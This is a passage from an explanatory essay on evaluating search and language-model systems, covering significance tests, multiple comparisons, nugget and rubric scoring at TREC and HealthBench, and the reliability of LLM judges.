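| Randomisation | Average difference, recalculated with labels swapped | 0.014 |
| Paired t-test | Average difference and its standard error | 0.015 |
| Wilcoxon | Ranks of the differences by size | 0.056 |
| Sign | Number of topics each system won | 0.322 |

A won on only 29 topics, but its wins were larger than its losses. The sign test ignores the sizes of the wins and losses, and the Wilcoxon test uses only part of that information. For pairs of systems that were not overwhelmingly different, the first three tests typically gave p-values within about 0.01 of one another. The Wilcoxon test differed from them by about 0.15 and the sign test by about 0.26. Smucker and colleagues recommended the randomisation test and wanted researchers to stop using the Wilcoxon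 and sign tests to compare averages, though Ferro and Sanderson note that some still use Wilcoxon. In *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Smucker, Allan and Carterette found that the first three tests began to disagree when they reduced the number of topics to as few as 10.

The sign test is appropriate when raters give only preferences, as voters on Chatbot Arena do. But a model can win more comparisons and still have the lower average score, for example if it is slightly better than the other model on 60 prompts and much worse on the remaining 40. An evaluator should decide whether wins or average scores matter before choosing a test.

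None of these tests can show that a result holds for other kinds of request. Smucker and colleagues point out that raters select TREC's topics by hand, not at random from a larger set. The questions in most language model benchmarks aren't a random sample of what people ask either.

### When there are many comparisons

If each comparison has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in $m$ independent comparisons is $1-(1-0.05)^m$, which is 64 percent for 20 comparisons. A researcher with ten versions of a search engine, for example, has 45 pairs to compare. The formula is only a rough guide because real comparisons usually share topics and systems, but the risk still grows quickly with the number of comparisons.

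The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of comparisons. With 50 topics and the same standard deviation of 0.2, it raises the gap needed from 0.057 to about 0.10 when comparing all pairs among ten versions, and to about 0.14 among 100 runs. Another method, Tukey's honestly significant difference, estimates the noise from all the runs together and sets a single threshold for all pairs.

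Ferro and Sanderson applied such corrections to repeated splits of TREC topics. They conclude that search experiments probably contain many false alarms and that correction is critical. They also question older studies that found test collections reliable, because most of them compared every run submitted to a TREC task, whereas a typical researcher compares several versions of one system.

Many teams use the same collection for years and publish mainly their successes, so nobody knows how many comparisons to correct for. Carterette (2012) showed in *Multiple testing in statistical analysis of systems-based information retrieval experiments* that correcting for more of these comparisons can raise p-values by orders of magnitude. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that published systems are often "just lucky" or have beaten a weak competitor.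 Publishing only significant results also exaggerates improvements. If a method's true gain is 0.02 and researchers publish only when a test on 50 topics finds a significant gain, every published gain will be at least 0.057, nearly three times the true gain.

Language model developers face the same problem when they choose among versions of a model. Suppose 30 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of one percentage point. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score two points above its true level. A developer can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose a version and reporting its score on another.

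### Different words for the same request

TREC tests normally use a single query for each topic, though people who want the same thing type different words. Bailey and colleagues wrote short stories to explain 180 TREC topics and asked crowd workers what they would type first. After cleaning, they had 7,969 queries from 98 workers, about 44 per topic. For a story about a city's new recycling programme, 11 people typed "successful recycling projects", while others typed "zero waste policy" or "council website".

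Bailey and colleagues ran the queries through two ranking methods, added the runs from the original TREC tasks, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. For average precision, query wording accounted for 55 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for system and topic. The system accounted for 20 percent and the topic for 14 percent, each after allowing for the other two factors. These percentages have different bases, so they need not add up to 100. Three other measures gave similar results. One ranking method scored higher on average, but for most topics the other scored higher with at least one wording.

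These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The analysis had nearly 5,000 wordings but only about 150 systems, and a factor with so many values will seem to explain some variation by chance. Applying a standard correction to the published figures lowers wording's share to about 43 percent, still more than twice the system's share. Each wording also belongs to only one topic, so the analysis may attribute some of the topic's difficulty to its wordings. This could explain why topics seem to matter less here than in the Query Track. The workers' queries also retrieved many documents that nobody had judged, so some of the low scores may reflect pool bias.

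An evaluator who tests one wording per topic can't tell whether the winner is better at the task or just better with those words. Testing several wordings helps, but the wordings don't count as separate topics, because a topic that is hard in one wording tends to be hard in the others. Fifty topics with ten wordings each provide much less information than 500 topics.

### Error bars for language model scores

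People who evaluate language models have begun to adopt these methods. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended reporting standard errors, adjusting them when questions come in related groups, and comparing models question by question.

Comparing two models question by question can reveal a difference that is hard to see from their separate scores. In the earlier example, models A and B gave different answers to 150 of 1,000 questions, and A was right on 80 of those and B on 50. Suppose their total scores are 80 and 77 percent. The standard error of the paired difference is only 1.1 points, so A's lead of 3 points is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01. A reader who looked only at the separate scores could miss this, because each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and the intervals overlap.

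Pairing helps more when different models find the same questions hard, and they often do. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to succeed and fail on the same experiments. It attributes the difficulty of an experiment mostly to the task rather than the model.

Related questions have the opposite effect and make a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. If a test asks $m$ questions about each passage of text, and results within a passage have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

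$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If there are ten questions per passage and scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean score is 3.7 times what it would be if the questions were unrelated. A thousand questions about 100 passages then give an estimate only as precise as about 270 unrelated questions would, and the ordinary standard error, which ignores the correlation, is just over half as large as it should be. Miller found popular benchmarks on which the correct standard error was more than three times the ordinary one.

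Many published comparisons from 2025 and 2026 still give one percentage per model and no results for individual questions, so readers can't do a paired test. This matters when the leaders are close. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, a model one point behind the leader has solved five fewer. If each model solved some problems that the other didn't, 50 in all, the lead would have to be about 2.8 points to be significant. Smucker and colleagues could test runs that were up to 13 years old because TREC had kept them. Language model developers could allow the same by publishing every answer and its mark. They could also report how many versions and prompt wordings they tried, which readers need in order to correct for multiple comparisons.

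### Answers and verdicts that change between calls

Most search engines in TREC-style tests return the same list every time for the same query. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score can change even when the questions don't. Suppose a model always gives the same result on 400 of 500 questions and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 100. Two runs of this model will differ by up to 2.8 points 95% of the time. A developer who changed something between the runs might mistake a two-point gain for progress. Averaging four runs before the change and four after it would halve the uncertainty.

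An average also doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same few questions or fails occasionally on all of them. Two models that are each right 97 percent of the time can differ in what share of questions they answer correctly four times in a row. That share is 97 percent if a model always fails on the same 3 percent of questions, but only 89 percent if it has a 3 percent chance of failing on any given attempt.

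*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reliability with 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The researchers kept only those starting prompts on which at least one of five recent models failed in four attempts, so these rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

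Kelly and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals, which matter because the stricter score is based on only 136 families. If each family counts as a single pass or fail, a score of 86 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. They also say that few benchmarks for leading models measure consistency across runs or variants, and that they know of none that measures both on basic text and image tasks.

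LLM judges add another source of chance when they give the same response a different mark on a second call. If an evaluator collects $k$ responses to each of $n$ questions and has the judge mark each response $r$ times, the standard error of the average mark is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{kr}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations due to the questions, the model's responses and the judge's calls. Suppose these are 1.5, 0.8 and 1.0 on a ten-point scale.

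| Questions | Responses to each | Judge calls per response | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |

New questions help most, because each comes with a new response and a new judge call. But when an evaluator compares two similar models on the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out. Repeating responses and judge calls then helps more, which is useful if good questions are scarce.

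Repeating a call doesn't correct errors caused by the judge's prompt. Thomas and colleagues note that LLM judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to the order of the examples in it. A judge whose prompt makes it favour long answers will favour them on every call. An evaluator can try several reasonable wordings and see whether the winner changes. If every wording shares the bias, the evaluator needs human labels to detect and correct it.

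## How can a free-text answer be scored?

Raters can judge a search engine's results one document at a time. A written answer is harder to score because it may be right in one sentence, wrong in the next and missing something important, and a single score doesn't show which of these happened. Search researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when their systems began to return answers instead of documents. They settled on scoring an answer by the separate facts it contains, and many evaluators of language models now do much the same with rubrics.

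Counting facts ranks systems fairly reliably if the test has enough questions. It is a poor guide to which of two answers to the same question is better, and it leaves out much of what makes an answer useful to read.

### Scoring an answer by its facts

TREC's question answering tests began in 1999 with questions such as how many calories are in a Big Mac, and raters could mark each reply right or wrong. Replies to a question like "Who is Colin Powell?" need partial credit, because they can contain some of what a reader ought to learn and miss the rest.

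Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, tried two ways of giving partial credit, using 25 questions and eight runs. For each question, its author and another rater separately gave every response marks out of ten for content and organisation. The rankings from the two sets of marks disagreed on 4 of the 28 pairs of runs. Then each rater wrote a list of nuggets, meaning facts specific enough for a rater to decide whether a response contains them, and checked each response against the list. The rankings by nuggets disagreed on only one pair, whose scores were almost equal. The test was small, but TREC adopted the nugget method for its 2003 question answering track.

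To write the list, the rater reads every system's response as well as the notes from writing the question. The rater then marks a nugget vital if an answer can't be good without it, and okay if it is worth including but not essential. Suppose a response contains $r$ of the $R$ vital nuggets and $a$ of the okay ones, and is $l$ characters long, not counting spaces. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{r}{R}\qquad \text{allowance}=100\,(r+a)\qquad \text{precision}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{allowance}}{l}\right)$$

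$$F=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much more recall counts than precision. TREC used 5 in 2003 and 3 in the next two years.

Length stands in for true precision because raters found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response. For example, it is unclear how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Without some penalty for length, a system could get a perfect score by returning the whole document collection. "Okay" nuggets add nothing to recall, but each one extends the length allowance by 100 characters, so including one should not change a system's score much.

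One question in the trial was "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The rater listed three vital nuggets (actor, accident, treatment) and three okay ones (his activism on spinal injuries, his autobiography, and his activism on embryo research). One system returned five fragments of news text, about 170 characters long in total, saying that he was an actor, that he fell off his horse, and that he had become a spokesman for the cause. This answer therefore contained two of the three vital nuggets and one okay nugget. The table compares it with two longer, invented answers.

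| Answer | Recall | Allowance | Precision | F ($\beta$ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's 170 characters | 0.67 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Same facts in 1,000 characters | 0.67 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Same facts plus his treatment, in 1,000 characters | 1.00 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Padding the answer to six times its length lowers its score by 0.04, and including one more vital fact raises the score by far more than that. A system should therefore write a long answer when it is unclear what the rater wants. Voorhees calls the choice of 5 for $\beta$ arbitrary. With a lower $\beta$, a system whose answers averaged 165 characters overtook the winner, whose answers averaged 936.

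### Who decides which facts are vital?

Nugget scores were noisier than scores for document retrieval. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that with 50 definition questions, the scores of two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95 percent confidence that the difference was real, and few of the 2003 runs differed by that much. For document rankings with 50 topics, Voorhees and Buckley had estimated a necessary gap of about 0.05 to 0.06. Raters' inconsistency explains a little of the noise. In 2004, 13 pairs of runs contained identical answers to this type of question, and in nine of those pairs the rater scored at least one question differently. In one pair, the rater scored 12 of 64 questions differently, but no pair's average scores differed by more than 0.012.

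The split between vital and okay nuggets causes more trouble. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) gives the example of a question about the F16 fighter aircraft whose only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. Any answer without that date scored zero, whatever else it explained. The median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. A question on which most systems score zero does little to distinguish between them.

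Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people classify the nuggets for all three years. Using one new person's labels instead of the official ones gave an average Kendall's tau of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88 for the three years. That is tolerable for ranking systems, but they saw no reason to prefer the official rater's opinion to anyone else's. They proposed a nugget pyramid, which weights each nugget by the number of people who call it vital:

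$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{total weight of the nuggets in the answer}}{\text{total weight of all the nuggets}}$$

Suppose ten people vote on the Reeve list, with 10 votes for actor, 9 for the accident, 5 each for treatment and spinal injury activism, 2 for embryo research and 1 for the autobiography. The system's answer then has a recall of 24/32, or 0.75. With a single rater who called only his treatment vital, the recall would have been zero.

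Rankings from the ten-person pyramid agreed better with each individual's ranking, with an average tau of 0.93 to 0.94. Some of that gain is automatic because each person's votes are part of the pyramid. A second rater provided most of the improvement, and adding more than two made no significant difference. TREC used pyramids in 2006, and Dang and Lin found in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* that pyramids made the evaluation more stable and better at telling systems apart, with little extra work.

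All ten people voted on a list that one NIST rater had written, so the experiment doesn't show how much scores would change if someone else had written it. The lists also had flaws. The one for AARP, an American organisation for older people, includes both "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements".

### Having a program look for the facts

A rater writes the list of nuggets once but has to check it against every new answer. *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) introduced POURPRE, a program that automates the checking by measuring how many of a nugget's words appear in the answer. Its rankings of the TREC systems were close to the official ones.

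Individual matches were less dependable. For "Who is Al Sharpton?", the nugget "Harlem civil rights leader" shares only two of its four words with the response "New York civil rights activist", though many raters would accept it. Another nugget is that capsaicin relieves the pain of shingles. One response attributed the relief to an epilepsy drug, which is a different fact, but it shares "relieves", "pain" and "shingles" with the nugget. Counting words probably worked as well as it did because most systems of the time copied their answers from news articles. Language models rephrase what they read, so counting shared words would miss many more of their correct statements.

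### Nuggets for generated answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection and have a language model write an answer from what they find. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which revived the 2003 method for TREC's 2024 RAG track and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for both of the rater's jobs. GPT-4o first reads passages that another LLM judge has graded as at least related to the question, and revises a list of up to 30 short nuggets as it goes. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4o then marks whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. The score has no length allowance, but the track limited answers to 400 words.

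The track had 301 questions from Bing's logs. NIST's raters had time to judge 45 runs on 56 of them. For 20 questions, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. For the other 36, they edited lists GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. In both cases, the raters then checked the answers without seeing any model output. The table shows how closely the fully automatic ranking agreed with theirs.

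| How raters made the nuggets | Questions | Tau between rankings of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Edited GPT-4o's draft | 36 | 0.89 |
| Edited GPT-4o's draft, smaller sample | 20 | 0.83 |
| Wrote them from scratch | 20 | 0.73 |

With 45 runs there are 990 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means about 56 pairs change order, and a tau of 0.73 means about 135 do. Part of the drop comes from having fewer questions, as the middle row shows. Pradeep and colleagues suggest the rest may be due to anchoring, where people who start from a draft stay close to it. If so, the top row overstates how well the automatic scores match independent human judgment.

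Agreement was much worse for single questions. Tau, calculated for each question and then averaged, was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the score and on how the raters made the nuggets. For vital nuggets and edited lists it was 0.49, which means the machine and the raters ordered about one in four pairs of answers differently. When GPT-4o only checked answers against the raters' edited nuggets, the average rose to 0.66, and about one in six pairs were ordered differently. A developer can use AutoNuggetizer to compare two systems over dozens of questions, but should not rely on it to find out why one answer failed.

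GPT-4o was also stricter than the raters. On the edited lists, it marked 27 percent of the nuggets as fully supported and 19 percent as partially supported, while the raters marked 36 and 7 percent. The main score gives no credit for partial support, so GPT-4o's scores are lower. This does not affect the ranking if GPT-4o is equally strict with every system.

For a question about African rulers and the triangular slave trade, GPT-4o's nuggets include the claim that the rulers' involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. An answer also written by GPT-4o gets credit for this nugget because its closing sentence makes that point in general terms. The list that raters edited includes more concrete facts, such as the sale of criminals and of debtors, and the same answer contains neither.

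### Checking the citations

An answer can contain every nugget and still cite documents that don't support it. Nandan Thakur and colleagues tested a separate check for this on the 2024 answers. A rater reads one sentence and the document it cites, then decides whether the document supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o did the same task.

Raters' labels matched GPT-4o's 56 percent of the time when they labelled from scratch and 72 percent when they started from GPT-4o's label and corrected it. Anchoring could explain the rise, but the model's label may also have helped raters notice evidence they would have overlooked. An independent person who relabelled some of the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original rater, which suggests that human mistakes caused some of the disagreement. Editing could still hide errors, because a rater who accepts a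 wrong label leaves no disagreement to examine.

### Longer requests in 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's track, which used 105 requests of two or three sentences each. An automated process wrote the requests from groups of related search queries. One is about the social effects of sport, including pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, drafted up to ten sub-topics for each request, the larger GPT-4.1 revised them, and people checked and corrected the result.

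Several models then drafted nuggets, which NIST's raters edited and assigned to sub-topics. A sub-topic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. This second score measures breadth and is much easier to do well on. The best run that raters checked by hand included 39 percent of the vital nuggets but covered 70 percent of the sub-topics.

Raters checked answers from 20 runs on 22 of the requests against the edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 checked the same answers against the same nuggets and scored every run 0.03 to 0.16 higher. In 2024 GPT-4o had been stricter than people, so an evaluator can't work out a correction for one model and apply it to the next. The published scores of the 20 runs give a tau of about 0.84 between the human and GPT-4.1 rankings, and about 0.82 when models also chose the documents and wrote the nuggets. The raters' top two runs swapped places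 when GPT-4.1 did the checking.

The track scored citations by weighted precision and weighted recall. Both give a sentence 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support, counting only the first document the sentence cites. Precision divides the total points by the number of sentences with citations, and recall divides them by the number of all sentences. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation, its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50.

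GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored every run higher than the raters did, among runs that both scored, but by very unequal amounts. Its weighted recall was 0.02 higher for one run and 0.31 higher for another. Raters gave a University of Tokyo run 0.54 and a Johns Hopkins run 0.41, while the model gave them 0.60 and 0.68, reversing their order. Upadhyay and colleagues consider the model a reliable substitute for raters when ranking runs, and overall agreement was high, but such unequal errors can make the worse of two systems score higher.

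Good citations and complete answers are different achievements, as the raters' scores for three runs show.

| Run | Vital nuggets | Sub-topics covered | Support (weighted recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The run with the best-supported sentences had the fewest of the facts that raters wanted. A system that copies a sentence and cites its source gets a full support score for it, even if the sentence has little to do with the request.

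### Who should write the nuggets?

In the experiments of 2024, agreement on single questions improved when people helped produce the nuggets and the model only checked answers against them. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write nuggets as questions with acceptable answers. The program then merges duplicates and keeps 20 nuggets per topic, using a classifier trained on nuggets that people had written. Questions make duplicates easier to merge. A list of statements might count the Statue of Liberty's height twice, as 305 feet and as 93 metres, while one question about its height can accept both.

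Li and colleagues tested the program on 59 runs from TREC 2025's multilingual report task. When the same LLM judge checked the reports against both sets of nuggets, the rankings from the program's nuggets and from human nuggets had a tau of 0.73. They then compared each ranking with one in which people both wrote the nuggets and checked the reports. Tau was only 0.58 for human nuggets with the LLM judge, and 0.51 for the program's nuggets with the same judge. Most of the disagreement came from the LLM's checking, since it was present even with human nuggets. The reports drew on news in several languages, which may have made them harder to check than the English answers of 2024.

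The checking was also hard to reproduce. On an earlier collection, other researchers had reported a tau of 0.73 using human nuggets and the same automatic checker. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 0.63. They attribute the difference to the model's randomness and to stricter versions of the checker.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people should write the nuggets even if a model could write passable ones. A person who reviews a model's nuggets tends to agree with them, so nobody independently decides what a good answer needs. In Dietz's prototype, an expert first reads anonymous answers in random order and highlights or notes whatever matters. A model then turns the note into a clearly worded question and shows which answers it would match, so that the expert can reword a question that is too broad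 or too narrow. Nuggets can be "must have", "should have" or "avoid", and an answer that contains an "avoid" nugget gets a lower score.

Dietz presents a tool without an experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the tool's lists are more stable than edited drafts. The final step seems risky because the expert checks whether the leaderboard matches their impression of the systems and can then adjust the weights. An expert who adjusts the weights until the expected system wins learns nothing from the test. It would be safer to fix the weights using some of the systems and then score the others.

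### Rubrics for language models

A nugget list is a simple rubric in which every criterion has the form "the answer states this fact". The rubrics that developers use for language models also cover behaviour, such as asking for missing information, and often deduct points. A prominent example is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, with 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each one, and the score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive point values.

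Suppose someone finds a neighbour unconscious and asks what to do. An invented rubric gives 10 points for saying to call an ambulance at once, 6 for explaining how to check breathing, 4 for plain language, and −8 for suggesting a drink of water, which could choke the neighbour. A response that meets the 10-point and 6-point criteria scores 16/20, or 0.80. If it also suggests water, it scores 8/20, or 0.40. TREC's vital-nugget score would be the same for both responses.

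To check GPT-4.1 as a grader, Arora and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of physicians on whether responses met 34 general criteria, which groups of physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a grader identifies the met criteria and how well it identifies the unmet ones. The researchers also scored physicians against one another in this way, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

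This result is weaker than it sounds because the physicians often disagreed with each other. Pairs of them gave the same verdict 55 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the theme, and coin tosses would match 50 percent of the time. The check also covered only criteria shared across conversations, while most of the 48,562 criteria each apply to just one. Those may be easier to grade, since "mentions calling an ambulance" leaves less room for opinion than a general criterion about suitable caution, but the published agreement figure doesn't show whether they are.

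TREC's experience suggests two inexpensive improvements to rubrics of this kind. First, a developer could have another expert assign points to the existing criteria, without having to write any. Those points are a judgment of importance, like the vital label, and most of the improvement from asking more people about that label came from the second person. Second, a developer could discourage long answers with a length allowance or a word limit like the RAG track's 400. HealthBench's formula has no penalty for length, so a model can collect points by mentioning everything a physician might have listed, and either measure would reduce that incentive.

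### What a list of facts leaves out

Shuffling the sentences of an answer would hardly change its nugget score, though it might make the answer unreadable. The score also doesn't depend on emphasis. An answer about a medicine gets the same credit for mentioning a dangerous interaction in its first line as in its ninth paragraph, where a patient may never see it. A rubric can include a criterion for clarity or for putting the warning first, but the grader is then giving an overall opinion again, which loses the advantage of small yes-or-no decisions.

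Scoring methods often fail to penalize false statements. The Reeve answer used 170 of its 300 characters, so under the 2003 rules it could have added 130 characters of invented biography without losing a point. Negative criteria catch only the errors that somebody anticipated. Checking citations catches more, but a sentence can be faithful to a document that is itself wrong. Language models have made it practical to list all the facts in an answer, which TREC's raters could not do. Sewon Min and colleagues did this in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a generated biography into single facts and calculates what share of them Wikipedia supports. This gives a real precision score, but only for subjects that a trusted source covers well.

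As with any answer key, good facts that the rater left off the list earn no credit. The list for Christopher Reeve doesn't mention Superman, so an answer that named his most famous role would have earned the same credit as one that just called him an actor, while using more of its allowance.

The rater in 2003 had at least read every system's response before writing the list. An evaluator who writes a rubric in advance can get some of the same protection by asking people to read a sample of whole answers and say which they prefer, without seeing the scores. In Voorhees's trial, the two methods agreed on the best two systems and the worst two. When a reader's preference disagrees with the scores, the reader should say what the preferred answer did better. If the reason is a fact or an error that the rubric doesn't cover, the evaluator can add a criterion and score every system's answers again.

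## Can a language model replace the human rater?

In the tests of generated answers, language models did parts of the rater's job, such as drafting facts and checking citations. Many evaluators now have them do the whole job. The model reads a request and an output, and its grade is used directly in the score.

Replacing human raters with a language model works well for telling good systems from poor ones. The evidence that it can distinguish between the top systems is much weaker, and those are usually the ones people want to compare. When a model's rating of a document differs from a person's, it is often unclear which is wrong.

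### From pilot studies to Bing

Replacing human raters with a language model is attractive mostly because it would cost less. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) report in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that judging 86,000 documents for TREC-8 took more than 700 hours and cost about $15,000. The total is affordable once but not every week, even though each document took only about half a minute and cost 17 cents.

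Faggioli and colleagues described a range of ways to divide judging between people and language models. At one end, people judge alone. In between, a model summarises each document for the rater, or proposes a label that the rater accepts or rejects. At the other end, the model judges alone. They thought the technology might not be ready for that, but raised the possibility that models would become better judges than people, and asked how anyone would notice.

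In 2024, Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft chose prompts that led a language model to produce labels matching feedback from people who had used the Bing search engine for their own purposes. The model's labels agreed with the searchers' own more often than did those of third-party raters, including Microsoft staff. Soboroff interprets the study more narrowly, as showing that the model was as useful as crowd workers but no better than a trained team whose labels had been carefully checked.

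UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. Its prompt contains the query, the passage and definitions of four grades. A passage gets 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if the answer is there but unclear or buried, 1 if the passage is related but doesn't answer the query, and 0 if it is unrelated. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues tried UMBRELA on TREC's 2024 RAG track and concluded that its labels could replace human ones for ranking runs. Adding human work to the process brought little benefit.

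*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) reports that judges of this kind regularly reach a Kendall's tau above 0.9 with system rankings based on human labels, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 with the labels themselves. Parry's human raters had a kappa of 0.34 to 0.47 with one another. On these figures, a language model can replace a human rater about as well as another person could.

### Judging as a contest at TREC

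In 2025 the RAG track made relevance judging a separate task. Participants graded passages from 0 to 4 for the track's long, multi-part requests. A passage covering one sub-topic of the request was supposed to get a 2, and one covering four or more was supposed to get a 4. NIST received 36 runs from five groups and compared them with its raters' grades on 22 requests. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best runs reached agreement fractions of 0.30 to 0.34.

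That fraction is hard to interpret. It is probably the share of passage pairs that the run and the rater put in the same order, because the track's overview mentions comparing pairs and ties, and gives a fraction even for runs whose labels were apparently not on the raters' scale. If so, ties could keep even a good run's fraction low. Kappa is clearer, and it was also low. The best run, from the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, had a kappa of 0.21. Two runs with an agreement fraction of 0.32 had a kappa of about zero.

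Better-known models did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.15, and GPT-5 had 0.10 when given the list of sub-topics. Settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-OSS 120B, also given the list, had a kappa of 0.17 at low reasoning effort, 0.21 at medium and 0.12 at high.

Differences in the instructions may explain some of the disagreement between the model and the human raters. The organisers' prompt for automatic grading subtracts one grade if a passage contains some irrelevant material and two if it contains a lot. Their description of the human raters' scale includes no such deduction, so a model that followed the prompt would give such passages lower grades than a rater who followed the scale.

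### Grades that are too high

Most studies of LLM judges find the opposite error, that the models grade too generously. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models regrade passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45 to 67 percent of passages higher than the human raters had, and only 5 to 12 percent lower. They usually called irrelevant passages slightly or moderately relevant, and seldom gave them the top grade.

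These models almost always had high confidence in their labels, even when they were wrong. The average probability they assigned to their own label was 0.90 to 0.99 when they rightly accepted a passage and 0.87 to 0.99 when they wrongly accepted one. Anyone who wants people to check only the low-confidence labels therefore has to calibrate the model's confidence against some human grades first, as Rikiya Takehi and colleagues have proposed.

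Yu and colleagues also showed the models two passages at a time, in both orders, and asked which was more relevant. The answer changed when the passages swapped places in 24 to 45 percent of all pairs, and in nearly a third of the pairs that set one of the best passages against an irrelevant one. When a model gave the same answer both times, it was right in 85 to 93 percent of cases. An evaluator who uses preferences should therefore run every comparison in both orders and count a changed answer as a tie.

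To find out what affected the models' grades, Yu and colleagues had another model rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made no difference. Shortening a passage lowered its grade, and lengthening a poor passage tended to raise it. In another experiment, they put a single sentence in front of an irrelevant passage. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence merely mentioned that the words "goldfish" and "grow" appeared together. They conclude that the judgments can be highly sensitive to length and to the query's words.

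In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found less sign of the second problem. They took irrelevant documents that search engines had ranked highly and compared a Llama model's grades with a keyword-matching score. The correlation was weak, at 0.26 to 0.28. The two results may be compatible, because nearly all documents that search engines rank highly contain the query's words, which leaves little variation to correlate with the grades. Inserting a sentence creates that variation.

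Generosity also varies by model. The table uses Saha and colleagues' results for a Wikipedia collection from 2009. Its last column gives the fraction of a true difference between two systems that would remain if the judge made errors at these rates for both, using the earlier formula for careless raters, $1-m-f$.

| Judge | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted | Share of a true gap that survives |
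|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 22% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 19% | 0.37 |

The irrelevant documents here are hard cases, taken from the top 100 of a ranking that combined all the submitted runs. Llama labels nearly all the relevant documents as relevant, but also most of the irrelevant ones, so an evaluation using its labels would need far more topics to separate two systems than one using either of the other judges. Llama is the worst of the three, but a developer who looked only at how many relevant documents each judge found would choose it.

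### The right label for the wrong reason

A judge can also label a document correctly after misreading it. The raters of the Wikipedia collection had highlighted every relevant passage in each article, so Saha and colleagues could check for this. They gave models six worked examples and asked them to extract the relevant text from articles that people had judged relevant.

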